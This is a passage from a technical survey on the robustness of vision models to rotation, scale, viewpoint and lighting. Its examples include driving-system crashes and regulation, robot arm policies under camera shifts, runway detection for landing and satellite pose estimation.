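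Ruan and colleagues describe the loss of other abilities as minor. It was minor on average, but scores fell by over 10 points on small photographs and on drawings. The ImageNet score held steady, but this is weak evidence that the model kept its other abilities, because the new training set included ImageNet photographs. The largest version of OpenCLIP, with 428 million parameters, lost only 4.5 and 3.2 points on the same two tests, so bigger models may lose less. Some of the loss may also come from further training in general rather than from the pull towards the centre.

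### What an architecture can build in

Giving a convolutional network four copies of every filter, rotated by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, makes it exactly equivariant to 90° rotations of the image. When the image rotates by 90°, each copy responds as its neighbour did before, at the rotated position. Taking the maximum over all copies and positions then gives the same output for all four orientations, much as scale channels do for size. Equivariance to other angles is only approximate because the rotated pixels no longer fall on the grid. Each extra copy of the filters also adds computation.

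A network that sees only a single picture cannot be exactly equivariant to in-depth rotation unless it responds in the same way to every picture. Suppose two boxes have the same photograph of a chair on the front, but one has a cup on its left side and the other has a shoe. Seen from the front by a distant camera, the boxes look identical, so the network responds to them identically. Equivariance requires a fixed rule that turns this response into the response after a quarter-turn, when the left side faces the camera. The rule gives the same result for both boxes, so the network must respond in the same way to the cup and the shoe. Any two pictures could be on the sides, so the same argument applies to every pair of pictures.

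As with lighting, the argument includes objects that people rarely encounter. The side of a real car is fairly predictable from its front, and a network can learn such regularities from examples, but it can't derive them from geometry. A complete 3D scan avoids this problem because a known formula gives the position of every point after a rotation.

Some networks also use an object's surroundings to recognise it. Madan and colleagues designed a network for their rendered rooms with one stream for the object and another for the whole scene. It named 83% of objects from unseen viewpoints, and 76% when the researchers heavily blurred the surroundings in both training and testing. They also report that adding a scene stream raised ResNet-18's score on unseen viewpoints from 63% to 72%. That comparison is doubtful, because ResNet-18 scored 73% without a scene stream in the experiment on varied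 training images. Surroundings help with a chair in an unusual pose at a dining table, but they may mislead a network when an object is somewhere unexpected, like a car on its roof in a field.

### Turning the picture upright first

If a network handles upright pictures well, a program can turn each picture upright before the network processes it, without changing the network. The method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) tries several versions of a picture and keeps the one that large pretrained models score as most typical. On small photographs turned by random multiples of 45°, it beat programs trained specially for each dataset and came within 0.9 to 2.1 points of a system given the correct angle.

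Uprighting helps some models much more than others. *Seeing Straight* (2025) found that uprighting rotated documents nearly doubled the accuracy of Tesseract, a classical text-reading program, and almost quadrupled that of docTR. Qwen2.5-VL, a large vision-language model, gained very little.

Many phones store portrait shots sideways, with a tag recording how to turn them upright, so rotated photographs are common. Shi and Gong (2026), in *Which Way Is Up?*, measured how much such photographs worsen the results of five models, including VGGT, that estimate camera positions and 3D shape from several photographs. They turned three of the 12 photographs in each set sideways and scored the estimated camera positions from 0 to 1. In a further test, they cropped those three photographs to a portrait shape, as a phone would take them, and ran each model's official software with them first sideways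 and then upright.

| Model | Score, all upright | Loss with three sideways | Official software, sideways | Official software, turned upright |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGT-Ω | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| VGGT | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| π³ | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| MapAnything | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.75 |

The official loading programs for four of the five models ignore the orientation tag, so a photograph that looks upright on a phone may reach the model sideways. The models' confidence is a weak indicator of this problem. For Depth Anything 3, a sideways photograph had lower confidence than an upright one from the same set in only 70% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Turning the photographs upright made π³ perform worse, because its software then stretched the tall pictures to the shape of the wide ones. Padding the pictures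 with blank borders avoids the stretching.

When a photograph's orientation tag is missing or wrong, a program has to work out the orientation from the picture. Two classifiers turned at least 95% of the rotated photographs upright, but they also turned 3% to 5% of those that were already upright. This lowered the scores by 0.03 to 0.06 on sets without rotated photographs. VGGT loses only 0.05 when a quarter of the photographs are sideways, so for VGGT a classifier could easily do more harm than good unless such sets are common. A program that estimates the direction of gravity turned none of the 407 upright photographs and corrected 97% of the sideways ones, which recovered 84% to 98% of the lost score. But it corrected only 15% of upside-down photographs, so Shi and Gong advise using it with a separate check for those.

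Uprighting undoes only in-plane rotation. In a level photograph of a toppled chair, gravity already points down the picture, so a correct gravity estimate will produce no rotation and the chair will still be on its side.

### When orientation or size carries meaning

A half-turn changes a printed 6 into a 9. If a layer's responses are the same before and after a half-turn, later layers cannot separate the two digits, and accuracy on them cannot exceed 50% when they are equally common. A program that turns images upright cannot reliably correct a single digit either, since both orientations look normal. For reading digits, training on small tilts of, say, up to 30° is better than training on full rotation.

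An overturned car is different because its category stays the same. A traffic camera should still report a car, but it should also raise an alarm. The invariance penalty and the pull towards an object's central point both make it harder to detect that the car has overturned, because they make the responses to upright and overturned cars more alike. Size can also carry information. With the camera described earlier, a pedestrian 34 pixels tall is about 50 m away and one 17 pixels tall is about 100 m away, so a response that ignores size loses this clue to distance.

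A system can preserve information about orientation and size by reporting them separately and making only the category label invariant. In the grid experiments, separate networks for object and view also recognised unseen combinations far better than a shared one. An uprighting program can also report the angle by which it turned the picture. Asking a general-purpose VLM for the angle is less reliable. In *RotBench*, prompting models to reason step by step improved their recognition of upside-down pictures but gave mixed results on quarter-turns. A system that relied on such a model might therefore detect that a car is on its roof but confuse a car lying on its left side with one lying on its right.

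## Failures in driving systems

A car travelling at 70 km/h covers about 19 m every second. If its software takes half a second to react and the brakes then slow it at 9 m/s², it stops after about 31 m, so the software has to recognise a pedestrian from at least that far away. Recognition can fail because of choices made before the drive, such as which streets and weather the developer filmed for training or where the cameras sit on the car. It can also fail because of darkness, glare, distance or an unusual pose on the road. Even when recognition succeeds, a crash can happen because the software planned badly, the brakes acted late or the driver didn't take over.

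### The operational design domain

A driving system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. The engineering standard SAE J3016 includes weather, location, time of day and road features among these conditions. For example, a system might be designed for dry motorways by day, or for a few districts of one city at any hour. Where a system needs a permit, the authority may limit its approval to a stated domain.

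A scene can be within a driving system's domain but outside its training distribution, because the domain is a description in words and the training distribution is a collection of images. For example, a man lying on a city street on a dry afternoon is within the domain "city streets, dry, by day", but he is out of distribution if nobody in the training footage is lying down.

A driving system also has to detect when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. This is easy if the limit is a speed or a line on a map. Glare and fog are harder for a system that relies on cameras, because they impair the same cameras it needs to detect them.

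In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 6 m. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track her, and it mistook the impact for a side collision. The planner therefore pulled the taxi over, which would have been reasonable after a minor side collision.

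An overturned lorry shows its roof or underside to the traffic behind it, instead of its tail lights and number plate. The tests on rendered objects suggest that a network could easily misidentify it. But a car can brake without identifying the lorry correctly, as long as some part of the system detects that a large object is blocking the lane.

### Moving a model to another car

A model can learn to judge an object's distance from how far below the horizon the object touches the road in the image. If a car's camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and sits 1.5 m above the road, a point 20 m ahead appears 75 pixels below the horizon and a point 15 m ahead appears 100 pixels below it. With the same camera 2 m up on a van, the point 20 m ahead appears 100 pixels below the horizon. A model that learned from the car's footage and doesn't allow for the new height will place that point at 15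 m.

Tilt matters even more for distant objects. From the original camera height, a spot 40 m ahead appears about 38 pixels below the horizon. Tilting the camera up by 1° moves it down about another 17 pixels, to where a spot 27 m ahead appeared before the tilt.

*Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues, 2023) tested models that turn a car's camera pictures into a map of the road seen from above. Small changes to the camera's height, pitch, yaw or forward position made the models perform much worse. The tests used synthetic scenes so that only the viewpoint changed, because real cars from two manufacturers would also differ in their lenses, image processing and the streets they drove through. The researchers then redrew the training pictures as the new cameras would have recorded them, which recovered an average of 14.7% of the lost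 overlap score (a measure of how well the predicted map matches the true one).

### Children and distance

By the projection formula, an adult 1.7 m tall appears 55 pixels tall at 31 m. A child 1.1 m tall at the same distance appears 35 pixels tall, the same as the adult at 48 m. A detector that starts to miss people below a certain pixel height will therefore miss children at distances where it still finds adults.

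In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), researchers labelled pedestrians in street photographs by age and ran eight pedestrian detectors on them. The miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Children's smaller size is probably part of the reason, but they may also be rarer in training footage and more often hidden behind parked cars. Comparing children with adults of the same pixel height would separate the effect of size from the other causes. The study tested research detectors on single photographs, so the figure does not show how often a production car would fail to brake for a child.

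### Night-time tests of pedestrian braking

How well production cars recognise pedestrians can be judged mostly by their automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, introduced a night-time test of pedestrian AEB in 2022. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned a basic score or no credit.

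Crash records show a similar weakness. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that pedestrian AEB reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads. Of pedestrians killed in traffic, 77% are hit in the dark, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the 2024 AEB rule from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator.

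Crash records reflect the performance of the whole system, from camera to brakes, so they don't show how much recognition errors contribute to crashes. Dipped headlights, for example, light only a limited stretch of road, so a car travelling fast enough could not stop in time even if it recognised an obstacle as soon as the headlights reached it.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester on a track, using a dummy that crossed the road in different clothing. The cars approached at a constant 25 mph (40 km/h), with no street lighting or with 10 or 20 lux at the crossing (Safety+Health, *Some automatic braking tech may not recognize hi vis clothing*). The US government recommends 20 lux.

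The Honda and the Mazda hit the dummy in most runs. The Subaru stopped in time in every run but one, according to Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025), and in that one it slowed by more than 80%. That run was at 10 lux, with the dummy in reflective strips, although the Subaru had stopped for the same clothing with no street lighting. When the dummy wore white, the Mazda slowed less as the street lighting increased.

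Darkness alone can't explain why the results got worse with more light. Reflective strips may make a person look like a few bright bars, a pattern that may have been rare in the training footage, but the study did not test what the networks had learned. Three cars are too few to represent the market, but the Subaru shows that a 2023 production car could stop for pedestrians in the dark at this speed.

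### What the US rule demands in darkness

The 2024 rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127, makes automatic emergency braking (AEB) compulsory on new cars and light trucks. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires pedestrian braking to work at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the official tests, the car must warn the driver and avoid hitting the pedestrian dummy by braking automatically.

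In the US darkness tests, light from sources other than the car must be at most 0.2 lux, a hundredth of the recommended level for a crossing. Testers run them once with dipped headlights and once with full beams. Euro NCAP, the European consumer tests, is milder. Its night tests mostly use street lights, with a single test on an unlit road with full beams at up to 60 km/h, according to Driving Vision News. Passing the Euro NCAP tests would therefore be weak evidence that a car can meet the US requirement with dipped headlights.

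The US tests also exclude rain, fog, debris on the sensors, and driving towards or away from a low sun. Tests of braking for a vehicle ahead take place only in daylight. The rule separately requires a car to alert its driver if it detects a blocked sensor, but no test measures whether the car recognises a pedestrian in glare.

Carmakers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the automatic emergency braking mandate, but this deadline will probably change. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving it to 1 September 2031, with another year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal is officially published, and the 2029 deadline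 stands until NHTSA adopts a new one.

NHTSA has become less optimistic since 2024, when it pointed out that many cars from 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the dummy, even at speeds above those in its test procedures at the time. Those results showed that some cars could pass some tests, but the rule requires every new model to pass all of them. The agency now fears that carmakers would be unable to certify some models and so couldn't sell them, Land Line's *NHTSA* reports.

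Safety campaigners call the delay unnecessary. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes their objection that the same government is speeding up the introduction of autonomous vehicles, which also rely on automatic braking. The main carmakers' association has challenged the rule in court. The case has been on hold since February 2025, according to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*.

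NHTSA had planned to include pedestrian AEB in its five-star ratings for car buyers from model year 2026, but Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that the agency postponed the change by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published the test procedures.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its report in 2019. It reconstructed what the software had computed:

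| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected an object by radar and classified it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 seconds | Determined that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 seconds | Began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

The car was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h) when its sensors first detected Herzberg in the dark, about 110 m away, several times the car's stopping distance. The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed her classification, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary when she was walking towards the car's lane.

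Recognition was part of the failure, but a wrong label would have done less harm if the software had kept track of her movement. The delay was a planning decision that Uber had made to avoid hard braking for false alarms, and the company relied on the human operator to act in an emergency. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 24 m away. Hard braking at 7 m/s² could not have stopped it in time but would have cut its speed at impact to roughly 17 mph, instead of the actual 39 mph.

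The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road. It also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its operators. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Tesla's driver assistance in glare and fog

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers and brakes using only cameras, and requires a driver to supervise it. When Tesla began to drop radar from its cars in 2021, it added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. NHTSA opened an inquiry into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

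In March 2026, NHTSA advanced the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes. In those NHTSA had reviewed, the software had not detected the poor visibility or had warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla concluded that an update to the warning software might have made a difference in three of the nine listed crashes. Another six incidents await analysis.

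These findings are strong evidence that perception failed in the crashes, but they don't establish why. Glare may have overexposed the images so badly that they contained no information about the vehicle ahead, or the network may have failed to use information that was there. The videos that NHTSA requested from Tesla in July could help distinguish the two, because if people can find the vehicle in the same footage, the images contained enough information to detect it.

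Nine crashes don't give a failure rate without the distance driven. NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage with FSD on and off in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). These figures would need to be broken down by weather and position of the sun to show how much glare or fog raises the risk. The crash count may also be too low, because gaps in Tesla's data made it impossible to identify all crashes consistently.

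The same letter raises the possibility that the drivers didn't know conditions had impaired the system. NHTSA wants Tesla to explain why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its sound, according to Playtech's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*. A driver can make up for the system's perception failure only if the warning is noticeable and comes early enough.

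In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 to complete eight of its answers (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). At that point, NHTSA had not concluded that the system was defective or ordered a recall.

In a more recent crash, on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones and flares, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said that he had been asleep with FSD on. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not confirmed this. Little about the crash is certain until they have the car's data. If FSD was on, the car's detection of the closure and its monitoring of the driver probably both failed, but if it was off, the crash is not evidence about either.

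### What radar, lidar, tracking and more cameras add

Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance from the time the echo takes to return, and its relative speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It works in darkness and glare, and fog affects it much less than it affects a camera. But it gives only a coarse outline of objects, and reflections can make it detect objects that aren't there. Many systems ignore echoes from stationary objects because bridges and road signs produce so many. This can make an overturned lorry or a parked patrol car harder to detect. Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", but its contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't show what the company concluded about removing radar.

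Lidar supplies its own light and measures shape directly, so it can detect a toppled lorry as a large solid object even if no network can classify it. Size still matters, because fewer laser beams hit small or distant objects. Beams spaced 0.2° apart vertically are 35 cm apart at 100 m, so about five hit an adult at that distance and about three hit a child. Fog also scatters the pulses, and a network that classifies lidar points still depends on the shapes in its training data.

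Tracking combines evidence from successive frames. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 60% of frames and its misses are unrelated, it has only a 1% chance (0.4⁵) of missing them in five frames in a row. But misses are often related, because a person the detector misses for lying down is still lying down in the next four frames. Tracking therefore helps most with brief misses, as long as the software keeps the track when the label changes, which Uber's software did not do.

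Several cameras let a car cover all directions and measure distance by comparing views, but they add little variety in viewpoint for distant objects. Two cameras 2 m apart see a pedestrian 40 m away from directions that differ by less than 3°, so if one camera's view is unfamiliar, the other's is too. At 3 m, the difference can reach 37°, which can be enough for one camera to show a leg hidden from the other.

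How a braking system uses its sensors can matter more than how many types it has. In the IIHS clothing test, the Subaru, whose pedestrian braking used a pair of forward-facing cameras, did far better than the Honda and the Mazda, which combined a camera with radar. The test covered only three cars, and their software also differed, so it can't show which sensor design is best.

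## Failures in robots, aircraft and spacecraft

A car can brake for an object that its software has not identified. A robot arm picking up a cup needs the cup's position to within about a centimetre, and a spacecraft docking with a satellite also needs the satellite's orientation. In such systems, a network can recognise an object and still cause a failure by estimating its position incorrectly.

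### Robot arms and moved cameras

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera pictures and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks in which the camera never moves. *LIBERO-Plus* repeats the tasks with changes to the lighting or to the outer camera, which views the tabletop and the arm. The camera moves up to twice as far away, moves 15° to 75° round the scene, or swivels by 2° to 10°. The table shows the share of tasks that six of the models completed.

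| Model | Original | Camera changed | Light changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 68.2% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.4% |

The benchmark gives one figure for all camera changes and one for all lighting changes, so it doesn't show whether changing the camera's distance did more harm than changing its direction, or whether coloured light did more harm than missing shadows. In a separate run, OpenVLA-OFT completed 57.3% of tasks with a changed camera, 82.1% with changed lighting and 39.7% with both. The last figure is lower than the 47% predicted by multiplying the two single rates, as Abbas and Deny did for rotation and size.

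The first two rows show how much a second camera on the robot's wrist helps. That camera stayed in its usual mounting, so these results don't show what happens when its mounting changes too.

Moving a robot's camera can cause errors in its policy, the learned rule that turns pictures into movements, for the same reason that raising a camera causes errors in a driving model's distance estimates. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels points straight down from 1 m above a table. A cup 20 cm to the right of the point below the camera appears 100 pixels right of the picture's centre, and the policy learns to reach 20 cm to the right when the cup appears there. If someone then knocks the camera 10 cm to the right, the cup appears only 50 pixels from the centre and the arm stops 10 cm short of it, although a classifier would still name the cup easily.

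Naming a cup only requires invariance to position and viewpoint, but reaching for it requires a movement that depends on where the cup is and not on where the camera is. The cup's position in the image depends on both. A policy could separate the two by using the table's edge or the robot's base as a reference, but training with a fixed camera does not require it to. In *ARGUS*, Sathua, Chen and Driggs-Campbell (2026) describe the failure to separate them as learning where objects lie in the image instead of in the workspace.

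Two other results support this explanation. In *LIBERO-Plus*, adding distracting objects to the table had little effect on several models, but moving the target object sharply lowered success. In *AnyCamVLA*, Heo, Woo and colleagues (2026) moved a camera on a real robot, and the arm still got near the object but failed to grasp it or put it down in the right place.

The effect of moving a camera depends on the size of the shift and the camera's distance from the object. In *GS-VLA*, Park and Kim (2026) moved the outer camera by random amounts while the model π0.5 carried out one group of LIBERO tasks. It completed 85% of them when the shifts were around 5 cm, 74% at 50 cm and 43% at 1 m. In other groups of tasks, even small shifts reduced performance. Heo and colleagues found that shifting the wrist camera by 3 cm can halve the success rate. This camera works at close range, where a small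 shift moves objects further across the picture. A 3 cm shift moves an object 10 cm away as far across the picture as a 30 cm shift moves an object 1 m away.

Lighting changes caused less trouble than camera changes for all the models in the table, and this often holds for later models. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), the success rate of GR00T-N1.7 fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% over three increasing levels of camera shift, but stayed between 61% and 67% over three levels of brightness change. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports a model that completes 85.1% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks without training on them. Its largest gain over its baseline, 23.5 points, was on camera changes. But the model in *Leap-VLA* (2026) did worse with changed lighting, where it scored 53.5%, than with changed cameras, where it scored 77.2%. The paper attributes this to the model relying on geometry and motion but overfitting to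 the colours and brightness of its training pictures.

### Correcting the features or the picture

More varied training data helps here too. After training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT improved from 55.6% to 92.8% on the camera changes in the final, harder set of *LIBERO-Plus* tasks. But the training cameras were only about 5° from the test cameras. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model trained on the same data completed 65.2% of tasks when tested from a different set of new viewpoints, and 42.1% after the largest shifts.

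Li and colleagues instead correct the model's internal representation. They leave the part of π0.5 that plans movements unchanged and adjust only the numbers that its image encoder produces:

$\hat{F} = (1+\gamma)\odot F + \beta$

Here $F$ holds 2,048 features for each patch of the picture, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ each hold one learned correction per feature, the same for every patch. These 4,096 values raised success under new viewpoints from 48.5% to 87.1%. A correction inside the encoder, with 4.7 million values, reached 90.8%, while adjusting 467 million values across the whole model reached 90.3%. All three methods learned from one demonstration per task, recorded from the new viewpoint.

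The researchers conclude that the fault lies in the encoder's spatial features, not in movement planning. The result shows that correcting the features is enough, but a correction at one stage can also make up for a weakness at a later one. In the cup example, a programmer could fix the error by adding either 50 pixels to the cup's position or 10 cm to the movement.

The other approach redraws the scene from the training camera's position before the policy receives the picture. Heo and colleagues use a network that generates this view from two cameras' images in about 37 milliseconds. Park and Kim use the distance of every pixel to move the visible surfaces to their place in the training view, and a small network fills the gaps. The table gives results for these repairs, all for π0.5 in simulation and averaged over the four groups of LIBERO tasks. The camera shifts differed, so the final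 scores can't be used to rank the methods.

| Repair | Needs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled features, Li and colleagues | One demonstration per task | 48.5% | 87.1% |
| Adjusted encoder, Li and colleagues | One demonstration per task | 48.5% | 90.8% |
| Generated view, Heo and colleagues, largest shifts | Camera positions | 45.0% | 92.5% |
| Redrawn surfaces, Park and Kim, shifts around 1 m | Camera position and depth | 45.6% | 85.3% |

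Redrawing works less well when its inputs are poor. When Park and Kim replaced the simulator's exact depths with those of a general-purpose depth network, success on one group of tasks fell from 86.8% to 44.5%, hardly better than with no repair. An error of 5 cm and 5° in the assumed camera position lowered success on long tasks from 65.4% to 41.6%. Heo and colleagues had to adapt their view generator to the simulator's pictures first. Without this step, π0.5 completed 33.2% of long tasks, compared with 49.0% using the uncorrected pictures.

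Heo and colleagues used the generator without such adaptation on a real robot, which succeeded about as often as it had with the original camera. Sathua and colleagues, also working with real robots, use VGGT to reconstruct the scene in 3D from two calibrated cameras, then draw it from one fixed viewpoint, both in training and in use. Trained on demonstrations filmed from many positions, their policy reached 90% success at unfolding a towel after a quarter of the training that an ordinary policy needed.

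Models with built-in knowledge of 3D structure can still fail under some camera changes. GeoAwareVLA, whose encoder is also VGGT, completed 82.9% of long tasks when Heo and colleagues moved the outer camera but only 5.2% when they moved the wrist camera. They suspect that its 3D representation had become tied to the wrist camera's position.

### Finding the runway

An aircraft can use a camera to measure its position relative to the runway as it lands. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) describes a common three-stage design. A detector draws a box round the runway, a second network finds features inside the box, such as the runway's four corners, and a geometric calculation uses the locations of those features in the image to work out the aircraft's position. If the detector misses the runway, the later stages have no input.

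*LARD 2.0* is a public dataset for the first stage, and it defines its operational design domain in numbers:

| Quantity | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance before the start of the runway | 6,000 m to 280 m |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | up to 3° either way |
| Angle of the descent path | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Yaw | up to 24° either way, 18.5° in the last 2,500 m |
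| Roll | up to 30° either way, 15° from 4,500 m, 10° from 2,500 m |

Across these ranges, the runway's size and shape in the image vary widely. The dataset's images are 1,024 pixels across and cover 60°, which corresponds to a focal length of about 887 pixels. The near end of a runway 45 m wide is therefore 7 pixels wide from 6,000 m away and 143 pixels wide from 280 m. From 6,000 m, a runway 3 km long is about 10 pixels tall on the shallowest descent path and 28 on the steepest.

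The sun's position varies too, so a pilot who has the sun behind the aircraft in the morning may fly the same approach into a low sun in the evening. The public datasets cover lighting less well than viewing geometry. The first version, *LARD* (2023), consists mostly of Google Earth pictures, which represent different times of day, and includes only 103 pictures from real landings. The new version has about 110,000 synthetic pictures of 260 airports from three satellite-image services and two flight simulators, but all in good weather. Choosing another time of day also doesn't move the shadows already in a satellite photograph. Among the other public datasets, BARS and most of RLD come from the simulator X-Plane. RLD does include varied weather.

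Bougacha and colleagues tested detectors on runways just outside the domain, where at least one quantity exceeds its limit but none by more than a factor of two. A detector trained only on runways inside the domain found 4,632 of these 8,178 runways, while one trained on runways both inside and just outside it found 7,808. This comparison probably exaggerates how poorly the first detector generalises, because many training pictures show several runways, and the first detector learned to treat those outside the domain as background.

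A detector trained only on X-Plane pictures did well on new X-Plane pictures but poorly on pictures from the other four sources, though the range of aircraft positions was the same. Training on all five sources gave the best average. The test pictures were also synthetic, so the results don't show how well these detectors would find a runway in pictures from a real aircraft's camera.

To certify a landing system, a developer needs evidence that the data cover the conditions in which the system will fly. Bougacha and colleagues cite a process by Cappi and colleagues that turns limits on the whole system into requirements that a developer can check the images against. Cappi and colleagues demonstrated the process on the first LARD dataset.

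A large dataset can still cover the combinations thinly, as with Madan and colleagues' rendered objects. *LARD 2.0* draws each of its six quantities at random and aims for 30 pictures per runway from each source. Splitting each quantity's range in half gives 64 combinations, so 30 pictures of a runway from one source cannot cover them all. Adding two kinds of weather and four positions of the sun would raise the number to 512.

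### Estimating a satellite's pose

A spacecraft repairing or removing a satellite has to know the satellite's pose, meaning its position and orientation, with three numbers for each. With a 3D model of the satellite, one picture can be enough to estimate it. Some methods find known points in the picture, such as the corners of a solar panel, and calculate the pose that would make them appear where they do. Others train a network to output the pose directly.

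*Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* (2025) explains that almost no air scatters sunlight in orbit, so shadows are pitch black and bright metal causes glare. Developers train models mostly on rendered images because real pictures from orbit are scarce.

The SPEED+ dataset tests how well models trained on rendered images of a satellite work on photographs. The training set has 59,960 rendered images of the satellite Tango. The test sets have 6,740 "lightbox" and 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs of a mock-up in a Stanford laboratory. According to *Bridging the Domain Gap in Satellite Pose Estimation* (2022), the lightboxes imitate diffuse light from the Earth, and an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight. *Domain Generalization for In-Orbit 6D Pose Estimation* (2024) calls the sunlamp set the hardest because the lamp overexposes the pictures. The mock-up's surface also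 looks different from the rendered satellite's, so lighting isn't the only cause of errors.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precision-Aware Illumination-Disentangled Vision Transformer for Spacecraft 6D Pose Estimation*, tested their network, PAID-ViT, on both renderings and photographs. One version's average errors in orientation and position were 2.7° and 4 cm on new rendered images, but 15.5° and 16 cm on the lightbox photographs.

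They also collected the published errors of other methods. One of these methods, SPNv2, from *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022), keeps adjusting itself on unlabelled laboratory photographs, as a spacecraft could on arrival.

| Method | How it finds the pose | Lightbox error | Sunlamp error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPNv2 with adjustment | Solver | 5.6°, 0.15 m | 9.8°, 0.16 m |
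| UAKD (2025) | Solver | 11.4°, 0.29 m | 17.0°, 0.37 m |
| UF-SPE (2025) | Solver | 4.0°, 0.11 m | 5.7°, 0.11 m |
| FastPose-ViT (2026) | Direct | 12.3°, 0.27 m | 18.3°, 0.40 m |
| Cov2Pose (2026) | Direct | 15.1°, 0.30 m | 29.1°, 0.43 m |
| PAID-ViT, full version (2026) | Direct | 12.3°, 0.14 m | 11.8°, 0.15 m |

An orientation error of 5.7° can misplace a part 1 m from the satellite's centre by 10 cm, and an error of 11.8° by about 20 cm. Newer methods aren't always more accurate. EagerNet, a solver-based method from 2023, has the best results in the comparison, though only its official score is available. This score is the orientation error in radians plus the position error as a fraction of the distance to the satellite. EagerNet scores 0.059 on the sunlamp set, so its average orientation error can't exceed 3.4°.

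PAID-ViT is the only method in the table with a smaller orientation error under the sunlamp than under the lightboxes. It estimates how reliable each patch of the picture is and gives a patch half the weight of an otherwise equal one if its estimated uncertainty (standard deviation) is twice as large, so a glaring panel can contribute less than a clean edge. Adding this weighting, separating structure from lighting and making some changes to training together lowered the sunlamp error from 15.8° to 13.3°. The experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed.

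The sunlamp set also leaves out the worst conditions. *Event-RGB Fusion for Spacecraft Pose Estimation Under Harsh Lighting* notes that the creators of SPEED+ removed pictures with severe overexposure and glare. An event camera, which records brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole pictures, still captured the satellite's structure in a similarly overexposed scene. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that their method still needs tests on real images from orbit.

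### Noticing an untested condition

Developers can list conditions in advance if a few numbers describe them, as with a robot camera's position, an aircraft's approach path, or the direction of sunlight on a satellite. Engineers can calculate the sunlight's direction from the orbit. Developers can then sample these numbers, or search for the worst case, and state the range in which the system works.

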